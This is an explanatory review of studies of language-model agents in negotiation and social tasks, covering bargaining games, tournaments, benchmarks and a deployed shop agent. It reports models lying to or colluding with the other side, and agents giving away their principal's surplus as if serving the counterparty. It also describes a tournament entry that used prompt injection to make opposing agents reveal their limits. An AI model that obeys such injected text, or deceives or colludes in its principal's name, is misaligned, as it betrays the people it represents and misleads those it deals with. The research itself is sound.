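# How language model agents perform in negotiation and open-ended social tasks

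## What the tests measure, and the difference between knowing tactics and using them

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a message. It becomes an agent when someone sets it to work towards a goal over many steps, by sending messages or using tools such as web search, email or a checkout system. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Since about 2023, researchers have set such agents to haggle over prices, play characters with private social goals and run small businesses. Unlike exam questions, these tasks involve another party who wants something different and responds to the agent.

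A language model can explain anchoring (naming an early figure so that later offers settle near it), walk-away points and the trading of concessions about as well as a textbook does, but it may not act on that knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

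Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between stating or recognising the right move and making it in the interaction. Measuring this gap requires some defined terms, because it is easy to misjudge whether an agent has negotiated badly.

### Limits, surplus and the pie

Suppose the seller of a used car has a $4,000 offer from a dealer and is negotiating with a private buyer. The dealer's offer is the seller's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, because the seller can take it if those talks fail. It sets the seller's reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before walking away, at $4,000. *Reservation point*, a reference page from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes this as the point where a party is indifferent between taking the deal and pursuing the BATNA. The buyer can get an equivalent car elsewhere for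 $6,000, so the buyer's reservation price is $6,000. Any price between $4,000 and $6,000 leaves both of them better off than walking away, and the set of such deals is the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA.

What a deal is worth to a party beyond its BATNA is that party's surplus. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests adapted from business-school exercises, write the surplus of party $i$ from a deal $\omega$ as

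$$s_i(\omega) = u_i(\omega) - b_i,$$

where $u_i(\omega)$ is the value of the deal to that party and $b_i$ the value of its BATNA. The two surpluses together make the total pie, and a party's pie share is its fraction of the total:

$$P(\omega) = s_1(\omega) + s_2(\omega), \qquad p_i(\omega) = \frac{s_i(\omega)}{P(\omega)}.$$

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 and a buyer will pay no more than 60. At a price of 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15, so the seller gets a quarter of the total gain of 20. A price of 55 would reverse the shares, but the total would still be 20, because whatever one side gains on price the other loses. Dividing a fixed total in this way is called distributive bargaining.

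The ZOPA may also be empty. If the dealer had offered the seller 65, no price could have suited both sides, and the right result would have been no deal. Zhu and colleagues used a scenario like this to screen models for their tests, and kept only those that reliably walked away.

Integrative bargaining increases the total value of a deal by trading issues that the sides value differently. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) retell the standard illustration in *Integrative Negotiation*, taken from a 1925 lecture by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett. Two sisters both need the only orange, and they cut it in half. Later they find out that one needed the peel and the other the juice.

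The car sale shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose the limits of 40 and 60 assumed a handover in a month. The seller is moving house, so a handover this week is worth an extra 8 to them. The rush is a nuisance for the buyer and makes the deal worth 2 less to them.

| Deal | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Total pie | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 45, handover in a month | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
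| Price 42, handover this week | 10 | 16 | 26 | 38% |
| Price 34, handover this week | 2 | 24 | 26 | 8% |
| Price 38, handover in a month | −2 | 22 | 20 | worse than no deal |

At 42 with the early date, the seller gives up 3 on price but gains 8 from the earlier handover. The buyer saves 3 on price and takes on a cost of 2. Both do better than they did at 45. The early handover adds 6 to their combined gain at any price. It also lowers the seller's minimum price to 32 and the buyer's maximum to 58.

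The deal at 34 leaves the seller with 2, less than half of what the less efficient deal at 45 would have brought. It still counts as a success in a study that reports the deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement), and it gets full marks in a study that reports efficiency, because the two sides' total gain is as large as it can be. The deal at 38 also counts towards the deal rate, though it is even worse for the seller, who would have done better with the dealer. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* uses the term "agreement trap" for accepting a deal worse than the alternative, and also describes the opposite mistake, walking away from a deal that would have helped both sides.

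A larger pie is also not always worth pursuing. The Program on Negotiation's *Expanding the Pie* quotes Michael Wheeler of Harvard Business School, who points out that 70% of a small pie may be better than 50% of a slightly larger one. In the car sale, those shares come to 14 and 13. A seller who sends an agent to bargain should judge the result first by the seller's own surplus, and give very little weight to whether the agent reached a deal.

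### Four explanations of a poor result

If an agent sells the car for 41 when the buyer would have paid 60, the price does not show what went wrong. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in a much simpler setting, a text maze with a key and a locked door. An agent there may have the wrong picture of where it is, favour the wrong outcome, or have the right information but not act on it. These problems can look identical from outside but need different fixes. In three of the failures the paper describes, the model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway. For negotiation, it helps to separate four explanations for a bad deal.

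An agent that doesn't use a tactic may not know it. One can check this by asking, and if the model cannot explain why an opening figure matters, its failure on that point is not a knowing-doing gap. A careful check scores the knowledge and the act on the same decision. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The model had fifty presses to earn as much as it could from a row of buttons with unknown average payouts. The researchers told it to write out a standard rule for this problem, which favours buttons it has seldom tried, then to compute the rule's values at each step and act on them. The computation pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, the model pressed the button the rule recommended only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons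 it had already tried. Gemma2 is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are out of date, but the method still applies.

A model may also know a tactic but not recognize when the situation calls for it. It can tell from the wording that a test question is about anchoring, but when a customer opens with a low figure, it has to recognize the tactic itself. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another party will do, and functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own action to that party. It finds that neither ability implies the other. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), seven leading models averaged 45% on questions about what others believed, but none completed any task reliably across repeated runs. Those tasks also require planning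 and working through partners who can take only certain actions, which probably explains some of the gap.

An agent can also recognise a tactic and begin to use it, then give way when the other side pushes. The shop's discounts look like an example of this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sums up earlier studies in which models accepted deals at a loss, lost track of their goals between rounds, and made irrational concessions to opponents who pressed them. A single question cannot expose this failure, because it appears only over several rounds against a persistent opponent.

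Finally, the agent may not treat the assigned goal as its own. An agent that lets the car go for 41 because the buyer asked nicely may be perfectly able to bargain, and may be acting as if the buyer were its principal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to measure this apart from ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and compute it as

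$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result the agent's abilities allow} - \text{random result}}.$$

Everitt and colleagues estimate a model's best possible result from how well it does each part of the task on its own. In the car sale, with invented numbers, suppose random offers would earn a surplus of 2, full use of the agent's skills would earn 12, and the agent earns 7. Its goal-directedness is then (7 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.5. A weak bargainer can therefore score 1 by doing its best, while a brilliant one scores 0 if it earns no more than random offers would. They tested models on building towers from blocks. Most models could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Most of the models they queried in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouragement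 in the prompt helped only somewhat.

Yielding to pressure and serving the wrong party are hard to tell apart in a transcript because both appear as concessions. Testing the agent without pressure helps distinguish them. If it offers discounts to customers who never asked for them, it is not yielding to pressure.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of these distinctions in an actual negotiation. Copies of the model Qwen3-235B played buyer and seller over ten terms of a car purchase, and in some runs only the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. The sellers' written reasoning shows that they took in the list. A competent seller would use it to concede on terms that matter less to it and ask for something in return. When sellers had the list, their average score fell by 0.044 and the buyers'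 rose by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. Each of the averages behind the sellers' fall has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the fall is too small to conclude that the information harmed them, but it plainly didn't help them as it should have. Sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted and took little or nothing in exchange. Ignorance of the buyer's wishes therefore can't explain the result, but it remains unclear whether the sellers missed the chance to trade or were in effect looking after the buyer.

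### The claim under test

When language models act for a principal in negotiations and open-ended social tasks, they often fail to make moves that they can state or recognise as right, and the principal gets less than the model's knowledge would have allowed. How often this happens has to be stated for particular models at particular dates. A sound result from 2024 may not apply to a model released in late 2026.

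Some findings would count against the claim that models know negotiation tactics but fail to use them. If a model bargains badly and also can't say what to do when asked, it lacks the knowledge, and the claim is wrong about that model. If a model does as well as skilled people in the same role, against opponents who resist, then any remaining gap between what it knows and what it does is doing little harm to whoever it represents. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of this, having found that GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie when it negotiated against trained business students over price alone. Comparison with people can also help show whether a lapse is specific to language models, since the Program on Negotiation describes both bad agreements and missed ones as surprisingly common in business.

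A high score does not show that an agent negotiates well if its opponent was weak. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, buyers did much better than sellers even when neither had any information about the other (0.650 against 0.446), largely because sellers gave up the features they preferred without getting a higher price for them. The buyers' scores alone would have made them look like good negotiators. Conceding is also not a failure if the person the agent represents wanted it to concede. A test that scores profit measures the wrong thing for a shopkeeper who prefers goodwill to profit.

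Models achieve some of their strong results by lying to the other side or colluding with it. This is some evidence that they can pursue a goal, though few of the people they act for would welcome this behavior.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Bargaining games with fixed payoffs give the most exact measurements. The researcher sets each side's limits, and so can compute the surplus, each side's share of it and the best available deal, and can repeat the game hundreds of times with one thing changed. In mirror-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself, so its average share over both seats is always one half, and only the total surplus and the deal rate are informative. Shares become informative in cross-play, where different models negotiate with each other. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out that a price mentioned in free conversation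 may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market, so many studies make agents submit formal offers alongside their messages.

Many social goals, such as consoling a friend or refusing a favour without losing the friendship, have no payoff to compute. To test these, researchers stage a role-play and have a judge, usually another language model, score the conversation. Role-plays cover situations that price games cannot, but the scores are less reliable, because a judge may reward a graceful conversation in which the character achieved none of its goals. Checking the judge's scores against human scores helps. Zhu and colleagues did this for the model judges they used to rate lying and reputation, and still warn that some bias may remain.

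Vending-Bench, from the evaluation company Andon Labs, is a much longer test in which a model runs a fully simulated vending-machine business. The bank balance is an objective measure that reflects many decisions rather than any one conversation, so a test like this can show whether an agent keeps to a sensible policy over time. It is poor at showing why an agent failed, because a low balance may come from weak haggling, bad stock choices or lost notes. The suppliers are also software, and the designers chose how hard they bargain.

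Deployments put agents in front of real people, who try things that no designer thought of, but they lack the controls of an experiment. Anthropic's shop was a single shop running one model, with no second run in which the staff behaved differently. Its customers were also not typical, since Anthropic reports that its employees immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave. Such a case can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often it would happen elsewhere or which of the four explanations is right.

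## Bargaining games between models

In a bargaining arena, a program has two or more models negotiate under fixed rules, then calculates what each gained. One example is the price game in NegotiationArena, which Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built for *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*

Each model first receives private instructions. The seller learns that an object cost 40 units of an invented currency to produce, and the buyer learns that the object is worth 60 to it and that it has 100 to spend. Neither sees the other's figures. The seller goes first, and the two take turns for up to ten rounds. At each turn, a model fills in a form with labelled fields, where it restates its name, resources and goal, writes out its reasoning, accepts or rejects the last offer, and adds a free-form message and a formal trade. The program removes the reasoning before passing the rest to the other model.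 The game ends when one side accepts or the rounds run out, and the program computes the payoffs from the final trade alone.

The models restate their goals at every turn, so a bad deal is hard to attribute to forgetting. Researchers can also compare a model's saved private reasoning with the offer it then made.

### NegotiationArena's three games

Bianchi and colleagues tested the November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all now long out of date. Each pair of models played 60 games in each order for every scenario, because going first or second turned out to matter a good deal.

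In the price game, most pairs settled below 50, the midpoint between the two limits, so the models did better as buyers than as sellers. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid about 41 on average, which left the seller about 1 of the 20 units of surplus. In a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 misread its goal as selling at exactly 40, its own cost, instead of getting as much as it could.

The trading game gives one player 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other player the reverse. Each player has to maximise its total units, and X and Y count equally, so no trade can benefit both sides. A player should agree only to trades in which it receives more units than it gives. GPT-4 often announced that it wanted to diversify its portfolio and offered 10 X for 3 Y, which would leave it 7 units worse off. This worked against the goal it had just restated, though diversifying is reasonable advice for an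 investor. Win rates don't measure the size of a player's losses, so a player can win more often and still gain less on average. Playing second against Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% of the games that had a winner but gained only 1.38 units on average, while Claude 2.1 won 72% in the same seat and gained 2.45.

The third scenario extends the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. One player proposes how to split a sum, here $100, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. NegotiationArena also allows counteroffers. In games that had a winner, the player who started with the money nearly always kept more than half. Claude 2.1 averaged over $60 in that role against every opponent.

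In a side experiment with this game, Bianchi and colleagues came close to directly testing the knowing-doing gap. They presented GPT-4 with fixed offers of 0 to 10 units out of 10, twenty times each. In the classic two-turn version, GPT-4 accepted practically every offer above zero, which is the textbook strategy, and sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning. They then added a turn, so that the second player made the last offer and the first player had to take it or get nothing. Although the final choice was the same as before, GPT-4 now rejected low offers, and did so more often the lower they were. It seems more likely that GPT-4 had learned the right answer to a famous puzzle and did not recognise a slightly altered version than that it preferred fair offers, since it showed no such preference in the classic game.

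### Pleading, anchors and the midpoint

Bianchi and colleagues also tested pressure tactics by having two copies of GPT-4 play each other and telling one either to fake desperation and beg or to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played 80 games per scenario. Faking desperation raised payoffs by about 20% against the standard GPT-4. One buyer, for example, pleaded that its funds were very limited and that a price of 45 would mean the world to it.

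Insulting the other player was a riskier tactic. In the ultimatum game, a second player with a cunning persona got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, which the second player almost never did without a persona. Its average payoff was still about $49, about the same as without a persona, because some negotiations broke down and left both players with nothing.

The standard GPT-4 could not check whether the other side was really desperate, and it had no instructions to be charitable. It may have given in to pressure or started looking after the other party, but the two are hard to tell apart because a plea for help applies pressure by appealing to sympathy.

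GPT-4's final prices also tended to be higher when the seller opened with a higher price. Across 100 price games with varying limits, the rank correlation between the seller's first price and the final price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening always went with a higher final price. Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But differences in the seller's production cost between games may explain some of the correlation, since a seller with a high cost has reason both to open high and to hold out for more.

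The evidence on splitting the difference is more telling. If $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are the last two prices on the table, one from each side, the next proposal tended to lie near their average:

$$p_{t+1} \approx \frac{p_{t-1} + p_t}{2}.$$

People often meet halfway too, and it does little harm between two moderate players. Suppose the seller asks 58 and the buyer answers 42. Meeting halfway gives 50, an even split of the surplus. If the buyer answers 24 instead, meeting halfway gives 41, and the buyer gets nearly all of the surplus by naming a lower number.

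Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play a buyer who valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost. Such a buyer should accept the first price or ask for a lower one, but in 41% of games GPT-4 made a counteroffer above the seller's asking price, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Instructing it to be self-interested made no significant difference. They suggest that GPT-4 may have treated meeting in the middle as necessary for a successful negotiation.

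*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had copies of four smaller, somewhat newer OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano) haggle over a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. The models anchored at the extremes of the agreement zone and aimed at fixed points, regardless of which side had more leverage. The midpoint rule therefore does not describe every model, but these models also failed to adjust to the situation.

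### Private notes and public offers

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examines whether agents' offers contradict the private notes they write during a negotiation. The agents bargained over one or two issues, such as the rent for a flat, for at most ten rounds. Before each public message, an agent wrote a private note on which outcomes it would accept and which it believed the other side would accept. Davidson and colleagues counted its next offer as inconsistent if it asked for less than the agent had just called acceptable, or gave the other side more than the agent believed that side needed.

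An agent that offers more than it thinks necessary is giving away its principal's money. The second check measures how consistent an agent's offers are with its own estimate of what is necessary, where 1 is perfect consistency. In self-play, GPT-4 scored 0.92, GPT-3.5 scored 0.85, Cohere's command-light 0.78, Anthropic's Claude 2 0.77, Cohere's command 0.76 and Google's chat-bison 0.61. Meta's Llama 2 models were not scored because they failed to reach a single agreement in ten trial games. By this measure, the stronger models were much better at acting on their own estimates, though the check does not measure whether those estimates were correct.

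GPT-4 also followed the rules on message length and format perfectly, and yet it was among the worst at reaching agreement. Only 28% of its games against itself ended with both sides' private positions in line, compared with 61% for Claude 2. Failing to agree paid zero, so GPT-4 was not holding out for a better alternative. It used 9.6 of the ten rounds on average and apparently ran out of time. (GPT-4 was expensive to run, so its averages rest on about 15 games per setting, and the other models' on 25 or more.)

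All the models had the most trouble with cooperative games, where both sides could gain by finding a shared interest or by trading one issue for another. In cross-play, even the strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones. Bianchi and colleagues showed one way this can happen with a game in which GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an even split of $100. GPT-3.5, which had no money, proposed that they each give $50. GPT-4 explained the mistake but also raised its offer to $60. GPT-3.5 repeated the mistake in another form, and GPT-4 corrected it again and offered $70, which GPT-3.5 eventually accepted. A skilled negotiator would have explained the mistake and kept the offer at $50.

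### Six parties and a veto

Negotiations among more than two parties make coalitions possible and give a single difficult participant more ways to do damage. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise in which six parties discuss a project such as a new airport. One party proposes the project, and another funds it and has a veto. The others include environmentalists who want limits, groups that stand to benefit, and opponents. The parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, giving 720 possible deals.

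Every party has a secret score for each option and a minimum total it will accept. The agents speak in random order for 24 turns, and then the proposer names a final package. The package passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. About 55 of the 720 packages pass, and 12 meet all six parties' minimums.

Abdelnabi and colleagues first posted the work in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. With the best prompt they found, GPT-4 ended with a passing deal in 81% of games. Llama 2 70B reached 76%, Mixtral 8x7B 65%, Llama 3 70B 60%, Llama 2 13B 57%, Gemini Pro 45% and GPT-3.5 20%. GPT-3.5 had trouble with the arithmetic, and 19% of the deals it proposed were below its own minimum. It also revealed secret scores in a quarter of its messages. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning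 steps the prompt specified, and it fell to 30% when tighter minimums left only 17 packages that could pass.

In these games, Abdelnabi and colleagues first instructed every agent to compromise. They then instructed some of the GPT-4 agents, without telling the others, to give their own score much more weight than everyone else's or to sabotage the talks by isolating another party.

| Change to the game | Games ending in a passing deal |
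|---|---|
| None, all parties compromise | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| One party that wants limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
| The proposer is greedy | 27% |
| One saboteur, who chooses a victim | 63% |
| One saboteur, with a victim named in advance | 58% |

Each row covers only about 20 games, so the differences among the middle figures mean little, but the fall to 27% is too large to be chance. In some games, the compromising agents conceded so much to the greedy one that the final package over-rewarded it at the expense of the others, or even of the proposer. The saboteurs did worse when they had to choose a victim themselves, because they pushed packages that the majority disliked and the other agents tended to stay with the majority. They did better against a named victim, particularly when their preferences matched those of the proposer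 and the funder. The three then formed a powerful coalition, and the victim's score in the final deal went down.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* presents the game as a test of communication and negotiation, but *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) reports that a baseline with no communication did equally well, which casts doubt on what the success rates measure. GPT-4 could guess 61% of the other parties' preferred options from the project description before anyone had spoken, so a proposer can get quite far by inferring what the other five parties would probably accept.

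The 81% is therefore poor evidence of bargaining skill. Negotiation isn't needed to explain the greedy proposer's 27% either, since the proposer writes the final package and was told to favour itself. The harm to the named victim is more interesting because the proposer had the same instructions as in the cooperative game. If the effect holds up in a larger sample, it must have come through what the saboteur said.

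### Tournaments

While the early studies compared a handful of models, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) compared the instructions given to agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In February 2025 they held an online competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. OpenAI provided the model access. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss, and a rental contract and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those in the preliminary round. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

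GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and an effort to understand the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own. One of the researchers rated a subset by hand as a check. Vaccaro and colleagues then fitted the results to

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Dominance}_i + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the outcome for agent $i$ in negotiation $j$, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the two traits leave unexplained, and each $\beta$ shows how the outcome changes with one trait when the other stays the same.

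Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value for themselves, created more joint value and left a better impression on the other agent. Many participants had expected ruthless agents to win. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warm agents came out ahead overall because they reached agreement more often, while dominant agents lost much of their advantage when talks collapsed.

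An agent's average surplus is its deal rate times its average surplus per deal, because a failed negotiation yields zero. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations at an average surplus of 9 earns 8.1 per attempt, while a tough agent that closes 70% at 11 earns 7.7. If the tough agent closed 75%, it would earn 8.25, more than the warm one. The best style thus depends on how readily the other side walks away. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated coldly.

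The result on closed deals does not prove that warm agents gave more away. Some of their deals came from negotiations that a colder agent would have failed to close. These deals probably had less surplus to share, which would lower the warm agents' average even if they conceded nothing extra. Participants also chose their own prompts, so people who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing prompts.

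One of two entries that did well by methods specific to language models combined a line from the negotiation writer Chris Voss with prompt injection, which is text in a message that the other model follows as if it were an instruction. The agent got opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer, then objected to anything worse. It was one of the best agents at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. A model can easily repeat a rule such as "keep your limit private", but these opponents gave up the information when a message told them to.

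The other entry, which won the competition overall, told its agent to prepare before bargaining by working out its goals, the value of each item, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep these notes hidden. The agent earned the most points in the scenarios with several issues and received the second-best rating from its opponents. This preparation is standard textbook advice that a model could recite without help, so the prompt may have worked by making the agent apply it, though one winning entry can't establish that.

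In a follow-up, *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro and Curhan propose a design that would address the problem of self-chosen prompts. Researchers would set each agent's warmth and dominance themselves, for instance at 50 out of 100 on both, and pair every combination with every other. This could show whether a warm and firm agent does well against everyone or only against submissive opponents. The article sets out a research plan and reports no new results. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal a step from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same persona differently.

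Yale University publicised another set of simulations in a roundup dated December 5, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the analysis covers 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and examines which does best and why. The release named neither the models nor the winner, so it adds nothing yet to the evidence on how well current models bargain. The analysis may be separate from PieArena, for which Zhu and colleagues ran over 25,000 negotiations between model agents, because the totals differ and the release mentions no connection. It could also be based on part of the PieArena data.

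### The opponent's part in the score

An agent's tournament score depends on the other entrants. The prompt injection entry did well partly because so many of its opponents were vulnerable to it, and it would presumably score lower against agents built to resist it. An agent that always meets halfway looks competent among others that do the same, but does badly against one that opens with an extreme figure. Davidson and colleagues point out that mirror-play can overrate a cooperative model that others would exploit, and underrate one that does poorly against itself but would beat weaker models.

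The size of the effect also varies with the setting. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with a weaker agent than the seller's paid only about 2% more than buyers in evenly matched pairs. This is far less than the gap between prices of 41 and 50 in NegotiationArena, but it could still be a lot of money on a large purchase.

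Two agreeable models can also hide each other's weaknesses. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, any two agents that keep moving towards each other will soon reach a price that both can accept, without having to work out the other's limit, hold firm or find a trade between issues. When price is the only issue, this doesn't reduce their combined gain, which is the same at any price they agree on. With several issues, two such agents may compromise halfway on each one and never discover that one cares mostly about the price and the other about the date, so they miss a trade that would be better for both.

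Deal rates no longer separate the strong models. The blog post *llms better sellers than buyers* describes a benchmark of over 110 tasks, from used cars to software contracts, in which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 closed every deal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ran out of time in nearly half of its negotiations. A perfect deal rate shows that leading models no longer have trouble with the rules, as GPT-3.5 did, but it doesn't measure the prices they agree to. In an example from the Stanford article, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

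When both sides are models, a low sale price may mean that the seller conceded too easily or that the buyer would have beaten any seller. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing one of the models with a scripted counterpart that makes the same moves every time.

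## Tests that locate where a negotiation goes wrong

Deal rate and average payoff show how well an agent did, but not why. Suppose two sellers each average 30% of the available surplus. The first closes every sale and gets 30% each time, while the second closes half its sales and gets 60% on those. The first needs to hold out for more, and the second needs to lose fewer buyers. Deal rate alone would rank the first seller higher, and an agent that accepted every opening offer would get a perfect score. Even together, the two figures can't show whether an agent misread the other side or read it correctly and conceded anyway.

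To find out, researchers have tested the skills of negotiation separately, and have also built opponents whose rules they know completely.

### Testing each skill separately

*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) broke negotiation into 35 small tasks, using records of people bargaining, such as two campers dividing up food, water and firewood. A model had to answer questions about the situation or the conversation, or write the next message. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and four small open models, so its results are out of date.

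GPT-4 did best on most tasks. It averaged 81% on questions about the set-up, such as how many items there were and which ones its own side valued most, though a simple program could have answered them all from the instructions. It scored about 65% on questions about the final deal. Telling it to reason step by step raised its score on the arithmetic questions to close to 100%. It was also good at inferring which items the other person wanted most, while most of the small models did little better than always giving the most common answer. It was much worse at judging feelings, and its ratings of how satisfied people were with a deal correlated at only 0.3 with what those people reported.

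Five experts then rated 50 of the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for strategy. On the task of dividing books, hats and balls, GPT-4 nearly matched people on coherence (4.47 against 4.50) but scored lower on strategy (4.04 against 4.39). On the camping task, its strategy score was too close to the human score to distinguish. The other models scored significantly lower than people on strategy in both tasks.

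The errors look like those in the bargaining games. When a camper mentioned being good at making fire and offered to give up all the wood, the models didn't use this in their counteroffers. They also tended to accept unfair offers, and Kwon and colleagues found this hard to change by rewording the prompt. As GPT-4 read more of a conversation, it got better at identifying the other side's priorities and worse at recalling its own. An agent with this weakness could easily concede too much late in a negotiation, but tests of single replies can't measure how much it would lose.

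### An opponent with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent bargains over one price for up to ten rounds with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart has a reservation price, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The evaluator can see all three, which are hidden from the agent, as well as the formulas that decide the counterpart's every move. A language model, GPT-5.2, only puts those moves into words.

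The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its limit. If an offer is within the limit, it accepts with probability

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\Delta + \beta\kappa - \gamma\left(1-\sqrt{k/K}\right) + \rho C + \xi R\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. $\Delta$ is how far the offer lies inside the limit, $\kappa$ is urgency, and $k$ is the current round out of $K$. $C$ is how fast the agent has recently been conceding, and $R$ is 1 if its last concession was very small and 0 otherwise. The weights $\rho$ and $\xi$ depend on stance. In the mildest setting, $\xi$ is +0.40 for a conciliatory counterpart and −0.50 for an aggressive one. Holding firm therefore works on the first kind of opponent and backfires on an aggressive one, which also becomes less likely to accept if the agent concedes quickly.

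If the counterpart neither accepts nor leaves, it moves part of the way towards its limit. For example, if a seller has a limit of 40, last asked for 80, and moves a quarter of the distance, it will ask for about 70 next. The counterpart moves less if the agent has just made large concessions, so an agent that concedes in the hope of getting something back will do badly.

Some episodes have an ordinary zone of possible agreement, some have a more urgent counterpart, and some have no possible deal. Zhang and colleagues also varied how strongly the counterpart reacted to the agent's recent offers and whether its language revealed its stance. They added one version with noisy prices and another with hardball tactics. Each of the 13 agents played the same 1,800 episodes, so no agent could do better by drawing easier opponents. The table covers the episodes where a deal was possible. Surplus shares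 run from 0 to 1, and a failed negotiation counts as 0 in the last column.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Surplus share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 |
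| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model but the second-lowest surplus. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model included for comparison, earned about half as much as a rule that ignores everything the other side does. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to open high and give ground slowly. For example, as a seller who could go no lower than 49.6, facing a buyer who would pay up to 82.6, it asked for 88, then 83, then 79. The buyer accepted 79, which gave Claude 89% of the surplus.

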